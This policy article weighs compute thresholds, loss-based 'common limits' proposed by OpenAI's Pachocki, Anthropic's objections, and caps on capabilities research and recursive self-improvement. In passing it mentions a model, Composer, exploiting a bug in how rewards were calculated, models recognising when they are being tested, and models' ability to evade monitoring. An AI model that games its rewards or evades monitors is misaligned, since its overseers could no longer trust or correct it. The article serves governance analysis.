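The main criticism is that a threshold counts every FLOP equally, although some add far more ability than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with the high-effort setting of o1, a model OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Some of the gain came from longer answers, and the compute used to produce them doesn't count towards a training threshold.

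Rules based on training compute miss even more when a small model is distilled from a large one. The small model benefits from the large one's training, but rules usually count only the small model's own run. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Rules can also miss the compute used to generate synthetic data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 equaled about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. According to Epoch AI, current rules also leave out the training of reward models.

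Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Compute works well for this, according to Epoch AI, because developers allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and totals are comparable across companies. Regulators can then use tests and expert examination to find out what a model can do. The EU's power to designate smaller models fits this approach because it lets the Commission add models that the threshold misses.

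This defence assumes that the strongest models will usually be among those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's figures for 2026 weaken that assumption for California's threshold. If most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, SB 53 doesn't treat them as frontier models, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic can still apply its safety framework to them, but the law doesn't require it.

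Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, along with much weaker ones. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and better methods have since produced far stronger models with similar amounts of compute. Missing the strongest models is a more serious failure than checking some weak ones unnecessarily, and the EU's lower threshold has been better than California's at catching the strongest.

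SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. In November 2026 a report for the state recommended going further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its proposals include minimum standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These proposals are not yet law. Testing at every stage could find a jump in ability after reinforcement learning, even when the added compute is small.

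### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

AI companies have also begun to discuss voluntary limits that use a measure other than compute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they agree on limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Once companies reached the milestone, they could agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

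Pachocki chose loss because he believes most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a large body of data. On this view, reinforcement learning and other methods mostly make use of intelligence the model already has. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, which gives this view some support.

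Loss has one clear advantage over compute: it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even without extra chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to drive much of the recent acceleration in AI research. A limit on loss would have covered the efficient Claude models that fall below California's compute threshold, if it were set low enough to matter but high enough for those models to reach.

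Pachocki also wants companies to agree on how to evaluate the next, more capable models, and how to look for holes in the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses them. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI employees who defended the idea online described it as a starting point, not a specific rule.

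### Why does Kaplan think a loss limit could backfire?

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three problems with using loss as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the problems in detail.

Kaplan points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning at all. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable.

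Companies could also cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays as strong. For instance, a developer could hold back its best data until after it measures the loss, and call the remaining training mid-training. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but agrees that a developer could easily spoil its score on a particular dataset on purpose.

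Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Composer's broken tool calls are a mild example of this, because the model learned to exploit a mistake in how Cursor calculated rewards. Lorica notes that Anthropic also worries companies could use the time before a limit is lifted to find better ways to train.

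These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki asked for other measurements as well. Kaplan would keep loss and also measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both would therefore use loss alongside other measures, and they differ mainly over how much it should count. Pachocki hasn't said which other measures he would use or how they would limit post-training.

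Kaplan's measures have a practical disadvantage, since a company learns how capable a finished model is only after training it. But it can follow the loss during pretraining and stop before reaching a limit. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A workable scheme might use loss as an early warning and then test the model repeatedly during reinforcement learning, when loss is no longer informative.

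Kaplan also thinks his measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under it, a company would wait for some time after training a new model before using internal models that could advance the frontier to develop stronger AI. This would slow the feedback from one model to the next, whichever stage of training had produced the improvement. But the rule needs to define when a model counts as new. Cursor can release new weights every five hours, and if every release restarted the waiting period, the company could never use its latest model for research. If small updates didn't count, a company might split a large improvement into many small updates.

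### Can two companies compare their losses?

A common limit also needs a common scale, which the companies' published figures don't share. Companies measure most language models' loss per token, but they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a limit.

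Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters of text. The first splits it into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 180. The second splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.60, which also comes to 180. Both predict the text equally well, but with a limit at 0.70 per token, only the second developer would have to stop. The remedy is simple:

loss per character = loss per token × tokens ÷ characters

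Both models then score 0.18. The OpenAI employees who replied to such criticism said the adjustment wasn't hard, which is true for tokens.

The choice of text is a bigger obstacle, because each company has measured loss on its own data. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it was trained on. An independent body could keep such text secret and run the tests itself. It would still have to choose what kind of text to use, and a model trained mostly on code would do better on code than on novels.

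### Limiting research instead of models

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any plan that limits only how capable a model may become. Companies would keep finding better algorithms under such a limit, so progress could jump as soon as the limit ended or someone stole the research. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute and, as a second choice, delays before companies deploy new models.

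In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to cap all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities, whether for pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one that exempts some safety research, product development and outside access to models, and counts doubtful cases as capabilities work.

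This approach avoids most of the problems with post-training. A company gains nothing by moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or by calling pretraining something else. It also covers the experiments that use most research compute, which thresholds for single models miss.

The hard part is then deciding what each chip is being used for. Cursor's live updates improve a product for its customers and also make the underlying model more capable. They would probably count under the rule for doubtful cases, but a company would have a strong reason to argue otherwise, and an inspector would need detailed access to the company's work to judge. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a typical fine-tuning job, but a small experiment that finds a much better training method could matter more than a large run.

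California's November recommendations include, according to the Governor, a proposed power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor without human input. The power would apply whether the successor came from pretraining or post-training. Taken literally, though, "without human input" would exclude most current AI-assisted research from the cap, because people still choose many of the goals and check the results.
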